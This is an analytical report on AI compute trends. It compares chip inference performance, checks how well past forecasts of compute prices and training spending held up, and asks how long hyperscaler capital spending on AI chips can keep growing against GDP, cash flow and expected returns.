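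In November 2026, Epoch AI found that inference had improved faster than peak speed. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced its Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports the main result, that a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the agent workloads the index models, though it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. A GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100, so it provides about 15 times as much inference per dollar, compared with 2.3 times by Epoch AI's bit-operation measure.

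Part of the explanation is that Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips with fast links between all of them. A chip in one of these racks has about 1.9 times the modeled capacity of a nearly identical chip in a group of eight. Memory accounts for some of the rest, since a GB300 has 288 gigabytes and an H100 only 80. Old chips also look especially bad on workloads that barely fit on them. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a June 2026 benchmark in which each GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once, while each H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory, supported only 1.4.

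Inference speed depends on how many requests a system handles at once. Nexithon Technologies cites results for a system of Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, it produced 48,929 tokens per second in total, or 32 per user. With five requests, it produced 804 in total, or 161 per user. The larger load gave the operator 61 times the total output, but each user received tokens at about a fifth of the speed.

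Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× over the year Epoch AI studied, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. Forecasts of inference capacity that used only FLOP/s would have missed more than a third of this growth on a logarithmic scale. FLOP remains the better unit for training runs, and Carey, Cotra and CSET used it in their forecasts.

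### Nvidia's roadmap

In June 2024 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised a new generation of chips every year, with Blackwell Ultra (which became the GB300) in 2025, Rubin in 2026 and Rubin Ultra in 2027. Blackwell was late by perhaps a quarter, after a design flaw that Huang admitted was Nvidia's fault, but it still reached customers in 2024. Nvidia promised the GB300 for the second half of 2025, but Epoch AI's data already show $9.4 billion of GB300 sales in the second quarter.

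Rubin has stayed roughly on schedule. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) reported Nvidia's first measurements on working systems in August 2026. In November, NVIDIA (2026) published results from MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark. A benchmark needs only a few working racks, so it is weak evidence of how many racks Nvidia had delivered.

Nvidia announced in March 2025 that a rack of Rubin chips would be 3.3 times as fast as a GB300 rack in 4-bit arithmetic, and the specifications it published the next January matched that figure. Koparkar gives far higher figures, of up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt and 35 times lower cost per token. These come from Nvidia's own tests of agent workloads, at the point where the new system does best. The gap between them and 3.3 resembles the gap that the Inference Performance Index found between the H100 and the GB300.

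Nvidia's roadmap has never included prices. Rubin is coming about a year and a half after the GB300, so to stay on the trend of 49% a year it has to offer 1.8 times the performance per dollar. At 3.3 times the GB300's speed, it would do so at any price up to about $77,000.

### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | Assumption about price | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carey, 2018 | Falls tenfold every 12 to 4 years | 21% to 78% |
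| Cotra, 2020 | Halves every 2.5 years | 32% |
| Lohn and Musser (CSET), 2022 | Constant, or halves every 4 or 2 years | 0%, 19% or 41% |
| Rerun of Carey, 2022 | Falls tenfold every 12, 7 or 4 years | 21%, 39% or 78% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Halves every 4.1 years | 18% |
| Measured, bit-operations | Halves every 1.7 years | 49% |

Carey's forecast was the most accurate. Price-performance grew 49% a year, which means the price of a given amount of compute fell tenfold every 5.8 years. That growth rate is almost exactly the middle of his range on a logarithmic scale, but the range was wide. He also allowed for hardware that beats the usual trend a thousandfold, which has so far been unnecessary. The rerun of his calculation put 75% of its weight on the slowest of its three scenarios, and the outcome fell between the other two.

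Cotra's rate was below Epoch AI's interval. Her starting point was also low. She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, but an H100 rented at $2 an hour and running at 40% of its peak delivers about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

Lohn and Musser, writing for CSET, used a price of $450 per petaflop/s-day. At $2 an hour, an H100 provides a petaflop/s-day for $48 at peak speed, or $120 at 40% utilization. The $120 figure is about the 2026 price in their fastest scenario, in which the price halves every two years. Their simplifying assumption of a constant price made the old trend look unaffordable a little sooner, and nothing in the price record supports it.

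The AI Impacts figures behind Carey's slow case were based on 32-bit performance, and on that measure they were, if anything, too optimistic. AI Impacts had found gains of 15% to 26% a year, but the ordinary cores improved by only 5% a year between the P100 and the GB300. People who relied on such data were wrong to assume that AI would keep using the same arithmetic.

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu modeled how a GPU's speed depends on features such as the size and number of its transistors, then projected those features up to the physical limits of miniaturization. They expected 32-bit speed to level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Their summary concludes that gains with today's kind of transistor will become significantly harder to achieve around the mid-2030s.

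It is too early to judge the projected date. The GB300's ordinary cores, at about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, are just short of the projected range and only about 20% faster than the H100's were in 2022. The gain is small because Nvidia chose to use its transistors for other circuits, so it isn't clear evidence of an early plateau. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same chip does 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, already beyond the top of the range. The projection may turn out to be right about transistors but of little use for predicting the performance of AI chips, as happened with the last ITRS's forecast of gate length.

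None of these errors had a large effect on compute. Over five years, Cotra's rate makes computing 4 times cheaper and the measured rate makes it 7.3 times cheaper, less than a twofold difference. Even the tournament's median, the most pessimistic forecast that allowed for any improvement, would have been off by a factor of about three.

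## What happened to spending, and why the plateau forecasts failed

Buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. By then xAI had trained a model for roughly $490 million, although Pesenti had said in 2019 that nobody could afford an experiment costing nine or ten figures. The pessimists of those years were right that compute could not keep growing tenfold a year, but many of them were badly wrong to treat the end of that trend as a limit on spending.

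### The largest runs and their cost

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. That is 24 times as much as GPT-4 and 1,600 times as much as GPT-3, an average growth of 4.2× a year over the five years since GPT-3.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the run in two ways. The first multiplied about 246 million hours on H100 chips by around $2, the hourly price at which xAI could have rented them. The second added the estimated value that xAI's own chips lost during the run to the cost of the electricity. Both methods gave $490 million. Their agreement is only limited support for that figure, because both start from the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI had to infer from vague public statements by xAI.

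Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that the amortized cost of the leading training runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0× to 3.1×. Using cloud rental prices instead gave costs about twice as high but a similar growth rate, 2.6×. They expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's newest figure for cost growth, from November 2026, is 3.5× a year.

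Starting from Grok 4's $490 million, even the slower growth rate of 2.4× would have produced a $1 billion run by about May 2026, but no run that expensive appears in public estimates. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database in July 2026 still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. Either the cost of the largest run stopped rising for a year, or companies stopped publishing enough to estimate it. The second is more likely, because Epoch AI has had little data on closed models released after early 2025.

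The only ten-figure claim comes from Jeetu Patel, president of the networking equipment company Cisco, who put the cost of training a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. He may have been counting the whole cost of developing a model. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending goes to final runs, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a roughly similar pattern at two Chinese companies, Z.ai (12%) and MiniMax (23%). If a tenth of Patel's figure went to the final run, that run cost $300 million to $500 million, about what Grok 4 cost.

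Whether costs have passed $1 billion depends on which costs are counted. No known training run has passed that mark on amortized cost. Several have on the purchase cost of their hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading training systems now contain more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars. OpenAI's total cost of developing models had passed $1 billion by 2024.

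### Why faster chips are not cheaper compute

Epoch AI found that the largest runs grew each year through faster chips (1.41×), more chips (1.69×) and longer runs (1.53×). These factors multiply to 3.6×, less than the 4.2× a year that Epoch AI measured directly for the same runs. The gap arises because developers disclose different details about different models, so each trend comes from a different set of models. For the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year, which was not statistically significantly different from the direct measurement.

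Utilization may also have contributed. It rose about 1.1× a year among the 22 models with an estimate, which would account for 7% of the growth, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was small.

The 1.41× is a gain in speed per chip, but chip prices also rose, by about 21% a year from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300. If the price of the chips used in large runs rose about 20% a year, a developer who replaced every chip with the newest model would get 1.41× the compute for 1.2× the money, or about 1.18× the compute per dollar.

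Longer runs are spending too, if one counts the cost of chip time. A company that keeps its chips on one run for six months instead of three uses up twice as much of their value. On this view, most of the growth came from money:

> more chips × longer runs × dearer chips = 1.69 × 1.53 × 1.2 ≈ 3.1× a year

This rough estimate is not far from the 3.5× that Epoch AI gives for the growth of training costs. Purchase cost grew more slowly, by 1.69 × 1.2, or about 2× a year, because a longer run needs no extra chips. Looking only at the price of clusters would therefore have underestimated how fast developers were increasing the resources they put into a single model.

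A separate comparison gives a similar split. Compute for the largest language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 while costs have grown 3.5× a year, so each year a dollar bought about 1.4× as much compute as the year before. On a log scale, spending accounts for 78% of the growth.

### Chip sales from 2023 to 2025

The best evidence on the two factors comes from chip sales, where Epoch AI has estimated spending and performance per dollar for every quarter from 2023 to 2025. Adding up its figures for each type of chip gives total spending of $3.78 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and $60.12 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in 2025 dollars. Eleven quarters, or 2.75 years, separate the two, so the yearly growth factor is:

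> (60.12 ÷ 3.78)^(1/2.75) = 15.9^(1/2.75) ≈ 2.7

Performance per dollar rose 2.54-fold over the same quarters, or about 1.4× a year. Compute sold per quarter, the product of the two, rose 40-fold, from the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s to 5.4 million, counted in bit-operations. Taking logarithms:

> ln 40.3 = ln 15.9 + ln 2.54
> 3.70 = 2.77 + 0.93

Higher spending therefore accounted for 75% of the growth. If buyers had kept spending $3.78 billion a quarter, better chips would have raised the compute sold only 2.5-fold.

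The result depends a little on the method. The calculation above uses only the first and last quarters, and spending in the first was unusually low because the boom had barely begun. A trend line fitted through all twelve quarters gives spending growth of 2.4× a year. With Epoch AI's fitted growth of 1.49× a year in performance per dollar, spending's share falls to 69%.

The average also hides a large change over time:

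| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Compute sold | Share from spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2023 | 4.1× | 0.98× | 4.0× | all of it |
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | 2.5× | 1.44× | 3.6× | 71% |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.56× | 1.80× | 2.8× | 43% |
| Whole period | 15.9× | 2.5× | 40× | 75% |

In 2023, all the growth in AI compute came from higher spending. Average performance per dollar fell slightly because buyers rushed to the H100, which cost more per operation than some of the chips it displaced. By 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell chips were contributing more to growth than the increase in spending was.

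The split is an accounting one and doesn't separate causes, since the price of compute affects how much people want to buy. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes AI as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it gets cheaper that they spend more on it in total. If chips had not improved since 2023, AI services would have cost more, fewer people would have bought them, and spending on chips would probably have grown less. Some of the 75% is therefore indirectly due to better chips, though nobody has measured how much.

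### Why buyers kept paying

A training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars is easier to approve if its result is predictable. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size increase. Using these regularities, called scaling laws, a developer can train a series of small models, fit the curve, and estimate the error of a much larger model before paying to train it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error this way from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute.

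This made the technical result of a large run much less uncertain. Developers' habits fit this explanation, since part of the research compute that Denain and Wu describe goes to experiments at various scales. But a scaling law predicts error, and customers don't pay for lower error itself, so investors still had to guess what the better model would be worth. Scaling laws help explain why developers were willing to risk such large single runs, but they do little to explain why total spending on chips grew sixteenfold.

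Revenue growth is the best-documented reason, at least since 2025. OpenAI's annual revenue, extrapolated from recent months, rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number*. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

Anthropic's revenue quickly caught up with its computing costs. Epoch AI reports that in December 2025 the company's optimistic projections for the year were revenue of $4.5 billion and an operating loss, before depreciation, of $5.2 billion, which implies costs of more than twice its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, and a net loss of $23.3 billion. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributes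 the loss largely to computing costs. But Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion. Unless the two sources count compute differently, revenue exceeded that spending, and most of the loss came from about $30 billion of other costs.

Revenue from AI models cannot explain the start of the boom, though. Chip buyers spent about $39 billion in 2023 and $120 billion in 2024, but Anthropic had revenue of only $1 billion a year at the end of 2024. The leading developers did not use most of the chips either, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In 2023 and 2024 buyers spent this money because they expected revenue later or already had uses for the chips.

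Large technology companies' existing uses for AI chips matter more than accounts of the boom usually suggest. Meta runs its feeds and advertising on large neural networks, which outside analysts thought took about half of its AI compute in mid-2025. Google allocates about half of its machine learning compute to its cloud business, which rents much of it to other companies. Such companies could buy chips without relying entirely on chatbots, and could later reassign the chips to other work. Meta did so in late 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg promised its new research laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute".

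Companies also redirected money to AI chips. Hyperscalers' investment budgets have grown fairly steadily, at about 70% a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Spending on AI chips grew much faster than that in 2024 (3.1×) and about as fast in 2025 (1.6×). The comparison is loose because other companies also buy chips, but it suggests that chips took a growing share of existing budgets in 2024 and that this shift was mostly over by 2025. Chip spending would then be able to grow only as fast as the budgets.

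The purchases were also less risky than their size suggests, because a chip bought for training keeps its value if the model disappoints. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). xAI trained Grok 4 at Colossus. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data center and part of its successor to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, thirty times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training cost.

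This is strong evidence that the chips can be put to other uses, though Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium because of a shortage. In a glut, xAI might have found no tenant. Still, companies never had to pay billions of dollars for one experiment, which is what some forecasters had asked whether anyone would do. Companies bought data centers, used them for one run after another, and could sell the computing time they didn't need.

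The evidence that companies spent because their rivals did is weaker. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by taekim, reports that OpenAI presented its lead in compute over Anthropic as an advantage, but a company raising money has an obvious reason to do that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized unnamed competitors for taking too much risk, and said in February 2026 that his company was spending somewhat less than some of them. Investors seem to have liked this. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported in April that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened while Anthropic got credit for discipline.

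Anthropic then doubled its compute spending between the first and second quarters of 2026, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. Its revenue was tripling and compute was in short supply, so customer demand is a simpler explanation than rivalry. Meta, which was trying to catch up, is a better example of a company matching its rivals' spending.

Revenue and the reuse of chips are therefore the best-supported explanations. Both were hard to foresee in 2019. A company like Facebook sold no product that depended on having the largest model, and AlphaGo Zero could only play Go.

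### How the forecasts of spending did

The 3.4-month doubling did end, almost as soon as OpenAI published it. By OpenAI's count, AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2017, and no run used more until GPT-3 in May 2020. Grok 4, which came 7.7 years after AlphaGo Zero, used about 3,000 times as much compute. Doubling every 3.4 months would have increased compute about 160 million-fold over that period.

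With Epoch AI's much lower compute count for AlphaGo Zero, the increase to Grok 4 is about 770,000-fold, still 200 times less than the trend implied. That count would also make OpenAI's trend less steep, because AlphaGo Zero was its last data point.

But growth did not fall back to the rate at which chips were improving, as Carey had expected it would once the fast trend ended. If spending had stayed flat from 2017 and price-performance had improved 49% a year, the largest run would have grown about 22-fold by the time of Grok 4. Even on the count that gives the smallest increase, it grew 3,000-fold, and most of the difference came from higher spending.

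| Forecast | What it implied | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brockman's testimony, 2018 | Largest run grows 125,000-fold in five years | About 130-fold, with GPT-4 |
| Carey, 2018 | A company could pay at most $20 billion for one run | About $490 million by 2025 |
| Pesenti, 2019 | Nobody can afford a nine- or ten-figure run | Nine figures on amortized cost, ten on purchase cost |
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 | $490 million and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
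| Lohn and Musser (CSET), 2022 | A model like GPT-4 costs about $200 million | About $40 million |
| Rerun of Carey, 2022 | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Costliest run by 2024 is $35 million | GPT-4 had already cost about $40 million |

OpenAI was wrong that the trend would last several more years, although it had made this forecast conditional on enough economic incentive. It was right that absolute limits were far away. Epoch AI estimates that eight years later, investment in AI alone was approaching $1 trillion a year, the figure OpenAI had given for spending on all the world's hardware. A single training run still took a tiny part of that.

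Brockman's spoken forecast to Congress was about a thousand times too high. Whether his written forecast, of substantial increases every year for at least five years, was right depends on how one counts AlphaGo Zero. By OpenAI's count, two and a half years passed without a new record, while by Epoch AI's there was a new record every year from 2019 to 2023. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

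That $50 billion is also two and a half times Carey's $20 billion limit for a company. Carey was estimating the cost of one experiment, and none has come close to the limit, so it remains untested. But he based it on company budgets, which proved able to grow. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, most of it on infrastructure.

Cotra came closest on compute, partly because two of her errors offset each other. She expected the largest run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, twice as much as Grok 4 did, but she also underestimated compute per dollar, which was about 10¹⁸ FLOP for Grok 4. Her compute forecast was therefore only 20% too low. She also deserves credit for the $1 billion forecast, which readers at the time thought was much too high. Her forecast for spending after 2025 is still in doubt. She expected spending on the largest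 run to double every two years, or grow 1.4× a year, when it had been growing 3.5× a year.

Lohn and Musser were right that nobody would pay what the old trend required. Their cost estimate for GPT-4 was about five times too high because they assumed twice the compute and more than twice the price per operation that OpenAI seems to have paid. CSET's follow-up reported slowing demand for the largest models in 2023, when spending on AI chips quadrupled between the first and last quarters.

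The tournament's forecasts were the least accurate. Its median forecast of $35 million was already out of date when the forecasters made their last updates in October 2022, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, which cost more, that August. The forecasters couldn't have known this, but they also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years, and OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024 alone.

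Errors about budgets mattered far more than errors about prices. A 2020 forecast of AI compute in 2025 that got price-performance exactly right but assumed flat budgets would have been off by a factor of several hundred. A forecast that got budgets right but assumed no improvement in chips would have been off by a factor of less than ten.

### Slower growth since 2024

Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year, 2.5× growth in computing power requires spending to rise about 1.7× a year. This matches the growth of the hyperscalers' budgets and is well below the 2.7× average for 2023 to 2025.

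Growth may have slowed further within this period, but Epoch AI did not find the evidence statistically significant. Any slowdown may also reflect a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the quarter that ended in July 2026. Google's chip shipments kept growing. Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their total computing power doubled.

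Chip spending had an earlier pause of this kind in the first half of 2025, when it rose only 9% in the first quarter and 2% in the second while buyers were switching from the H100 to Blackwell. Sales of the H20, the chip Nvidia designed for China, also fell from $4.4 billion in the first quarter to $0.2 billion in the third. Total spending then grew 19% in the third quarter and 18% in the fourth, a pace that nearly doubles it in a year. It reached $60 billion in the fourth quarter, whereas a line fitted to the first half of the year would have leveled off at about $43 billion a quarter.

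## How much longer spending can grow

Chip spending cannot keep growing faster than the investment budgets that pay for it, and by late 2026 those budgets had grown larger than the cash the largest buyers earn. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the buying. Their capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, was $155 billion in 2022, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Wachter and Wachter expected about $755 billion for 2026, based mostly on the companies' own forecasts.

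Spending has kept to that pace. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the four largest buyers, excluding Oracle, spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' capex at 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 and 2.4% in 2026. These shares are rough because the companies also build abroad. Epoch AI counts only investment inside the United States in computers, data center buildings and networking, and got 1.4% of GDP for the first quarter of 2026, twice the share before the boom. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that the headline capex figures include spending unrelated to AI and leave out much of the capacity that companies lease. CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* puts AI's share of capex at about three quarters.

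Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before investment. In the three years to early 2026 it grew about 23% a year at the five companies, while capex grew about 70% a year. Epoch AI calculated that, on these trends, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Epoch AI's trend lines had put this point in 2027 for Alphabet and Meta. But a single quarter can be unrepresentative, and Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall came partly from a European fine and a stock of TPU systems that it meant to sell.

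The companies have made up the difference with outside funding. By June 2026 the five had raised $255 billion in shares and bonds, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Alphabet cut its yearly share buybacks from over $60 billion to zero and sold $50 billion of new shares, according to 董's *AI“资本局”* (2026), which describes Morgan Stanley research. The five have also committed to more than $3 trillion in future payments, according to a Bloomberg count in 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026). About $1.3 trillion of that is for leases, some lasting 30 years.

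### Passing 2%, 5% and 10% of GDP

Between 2024 and 2026, capex grew about 1.8× a year. At that rate, if GDP grows 3% a year, capex as a share of GDP grows about 1.75× a year (1.8 ÷ 1.03). The table starts from 2.4% of GDP in 2026 and gives the first full year in which capex is above each level, for this growth rate and two slower ones.

| Capex growth | Passes 2% of GDP | Passes 5% | Passes 10% |
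| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8× a year | 2026 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 1.4× a year | 2026 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 1.2× a year | 2026 | 2031 | 2036 |

At the recent growth rate, the five companies would spend $2.4 trillion in 2028 and $4.4 trillion in 2029. On Wachter and Wachter's projections, the 2029 figure is almost three quarters of what all American businesses and households would invest in buildings, equipment and software that year.

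Changing the measure moves these dates little. Each date comes half a year later if only the AI part of capex counts, and two and a half years later if spending is compared with the world economy, which is about four times as large as that of the United States. Doubling the ceiling delays each date by about 15 months. A forecaster can therefore be quite wrong about the ceiling and still be fairly sure that growth of 1.8× a year will end by the early 2030s.

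### Why chips cannot keep taking a larger share

Growth in chip spending equals growth in the budget times growth in the chips' share of it. In 2024 the five companies' capex grew 1.51×, while chip sales rose from 26% to 53% of it:

> 1.51 × 2.04 ≈ 3.1× growth in chip spending

The true shares are lower, since other companies buy chips too. In 2025 the ratio stayed at about a half.

Another doubling of that share would leave nothing for the buildings, power equipment, cooling and networks that the chips need. Alphabet puts about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centers. If 65% were the most that chips could take, their share could rise only about 1.3-fold more, equivalent to five months of growth at 1.8× a year. Companies can raise this limit by leasing their buildings, which CreditSights reports they increasingly do.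 Leasing frees capex for chips today, but the rent uses cash in later years.

### Ceilings from history

Carey and Cotra used past government projects to set a ceiling of 1% of GDP on the cost of a single training run. Anyone who applied the same 1% to the whole industry would have expected spending growth to stop in 2025. Other precedents imply very different ceilings.

| Precedent | Share of GDP at its peak | Same share of US GDP in 2026 | When AI capex passes it at 1.8× a year |
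| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo program | 0.4% | $126 billion | before 2022 |
| US telecoms, late 1990s | about 1.5% | $470 billion | 2026 |
| British railways, 1847 | about 7% | $2.2 trillion | 2028 |

The highest ceiling is 17 times the lowest, and there is no historical rule for choosing between them. The past peaks also may not show the most a country can spend. Telecom and railway building fell back because investors found that they had overestimated the returns. Telecom networks stopped looking profitable in 2000, when spending on them was roughly 1.5% of GDP, and AI data centers could stop looking profitable at a smaller share or a much larger one.

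### Ceilings from available finance

Pesenti's 2019 claim that nobody could afford a $100 million experiment and Carey's $20 billion limit for companies were both based on how much money companies had available. The same approach today starts with cash flow. Morgan Stanley expects the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to have operating cash flow of about $1 trillion in 2027 and capex of more than $1.2 trillion. If they could not borrow, their capex would be limited to that cash flow, about 3% of US GDP, and would then grow with it at 23% a year.

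The five companies can borrow, so the ceiling on their spending depends on how much they borrow. This table extends their 2026 capex at two growth rates and compares it with operating cash flow that starts at $1 trillion in 2027 and grows 23% a year.

| Year | Operating cash flow | Shortfall if capex grows 1.4× a year | Shortfall if capex grows 1.8× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | $0.06 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
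| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | $0.25 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $1.5 trillion | $0.6 trillion | $2.9 trillion |

American companies together issue roughly $2 trillion of bonds in a typical recent year. The slower spending path looks financeable, but the faster one would probably become hard to finance in 2028 or 2029 unless cash flow also grew faster.

Lenders seem willing to finance AI compute in the short run. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a buildout that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion of it pays for Google's TPU systems. A company created for this one deal borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data center projects. Epoch AI concludes that finance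 is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The Information argues instead that capital, not compute, is becoming the main bottleneck, citing demand that could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030 and require nearly $7 trillion. The two views are compatible if they concern different years, since the fact that lenders supplied $50 billion is little evidence that they would supply a hundred times as much.

### Ceilings from expected return

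Buyers should be willing to pay for chips as long as they expect the chips to earn back their price, plus a return, before they wear out or become obsolete. The yearly payment that recovers a purchase over n years at a rate of return r is:

> yearly payment = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Alphabet assumes its servers last six years. To earn a 10% annual return, a chip with that lifespan has to bring in 23 cents a year for each dollar it cost, while a building that lasts 20 years has to bring in 12 cents.

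The five companies' capex for 2024 to 2026 adds up to $1.36 trillion. If three quarters of it went to AI, split between equipment and buildings as at Alphabet, the payments come to about $195 billion a year, on top of running costs. If electricity, staff and research take half of all revenue, customers have to pay about $390 billion a year, or about $620 billion if chips last only three years. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $105 billion a year in the summer of 2026. Google, Microsoft and Meta also earn revenue from their own AI products, but the total was probably still well short of $390 billion.

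People often compare one year's AI revenue with one year's capex, which overstates the gap because a chip bought in 2026 will still generate revenue in 2030. For example, Dubach reports in *AI Capex Arms Race* that direct AI revenue covered about 15% of AI capex.

On the same assumptions, each dollar of yearly revenue justifies about $2.60 of infrastructure. If the two developers' revenue stayed at $105 billion, it would justify only about $275 billion, a quarter of the AI infrastructure that the five companies have already bought. If AI revenue reached $2 trillion a year, it would justify $5.3 trillion. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* reports an estimate by the consultants Bain & Company that the buildout would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that stock analysts expect the five companies to spend a further $5.3 trillion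 by then. So the current plans make sense if AI revenue grows about tenfold or more in four years, but the companies will have overbuilt if it only triples.

Wachter and Wachter work backward from companies' investment plans to their expectations, assuming that companies invest until the last dollar just pays for itself. The investment planned through 2027 implies that the companies expect AI to become about 2.7 times as productive. Wachter and Wachter then add a 50% chance each year, for two years, of another jump of the same size, and get extra GDP growth of 5 to 58 percentage points by 2030. These numbers reflect the companies' expectations, which could be wrong.

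Their model also gives a reason to expect that, without further jumps in productivity, capex will peak and then fall even if every investment pays off. When productivity jumps, companies invest heavily until they have the larger stock of equipment they now want. After that, they only have to replace what wears out. A stock 2.7 times as large needs 2.7 times the old replacement spending, which is about $420 billion a year if capex in 2022 was all for replacement. That is little more than half the 2026 figure.

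Only this third method's ceiling would have moved in the right direction as evidence came in. Anthropic's revenue rose about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, which raised the amount of compute worth buying, whereas a ceiling based on the Apollo program's share of GDP would not have changed. Expected returns also explain much of the available finance, because lenders study the same revenue forecasts. But a revenue forecast for 2030 can easily be wrong by a factor of five, which would make the ceiling wrong by the same factor.

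### Whether the boom can last

Growing revenue is one reason to think the boom can continue. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $31 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Amazon expects its cloud business to grow more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), found that existing data centers were heavily used and estimated that new ones would quickly earn back their cost at the prices of the time. All five large buyers remain profitable.

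Customers also want more computing than they can get. GPU rents rose 30% in early 2026, and the renters paid the full price. Axios reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. The usage limits are weaker evidence of a shortage, because many of these customers pay a flat monthly fee and extra use costs them nothing. An expert told Scientific American in *What is the AI compute crunch* that ten times the use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, while the customer still pays $20.

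Depreciation is the main worry in the accounts. If a company writes off its chips in equal amounts over six years and its purchases grow 1.8× a year, its depreciation charge in any year is only 36% of that year's spending, because most of the charge comes from earlier, smaller purchases. If purchases then stop growing, the charge rises 2.7-fold over the next five years. Today's profits are therefore poor evidence that the spending pays off. S&P Global finds that capex relative to depreciation is already higher than at the peak of the dot-com boom, although it thinks the financing is not yet as fragile. It sees a danger that companies will switch from cash to debt before the returns arrive.

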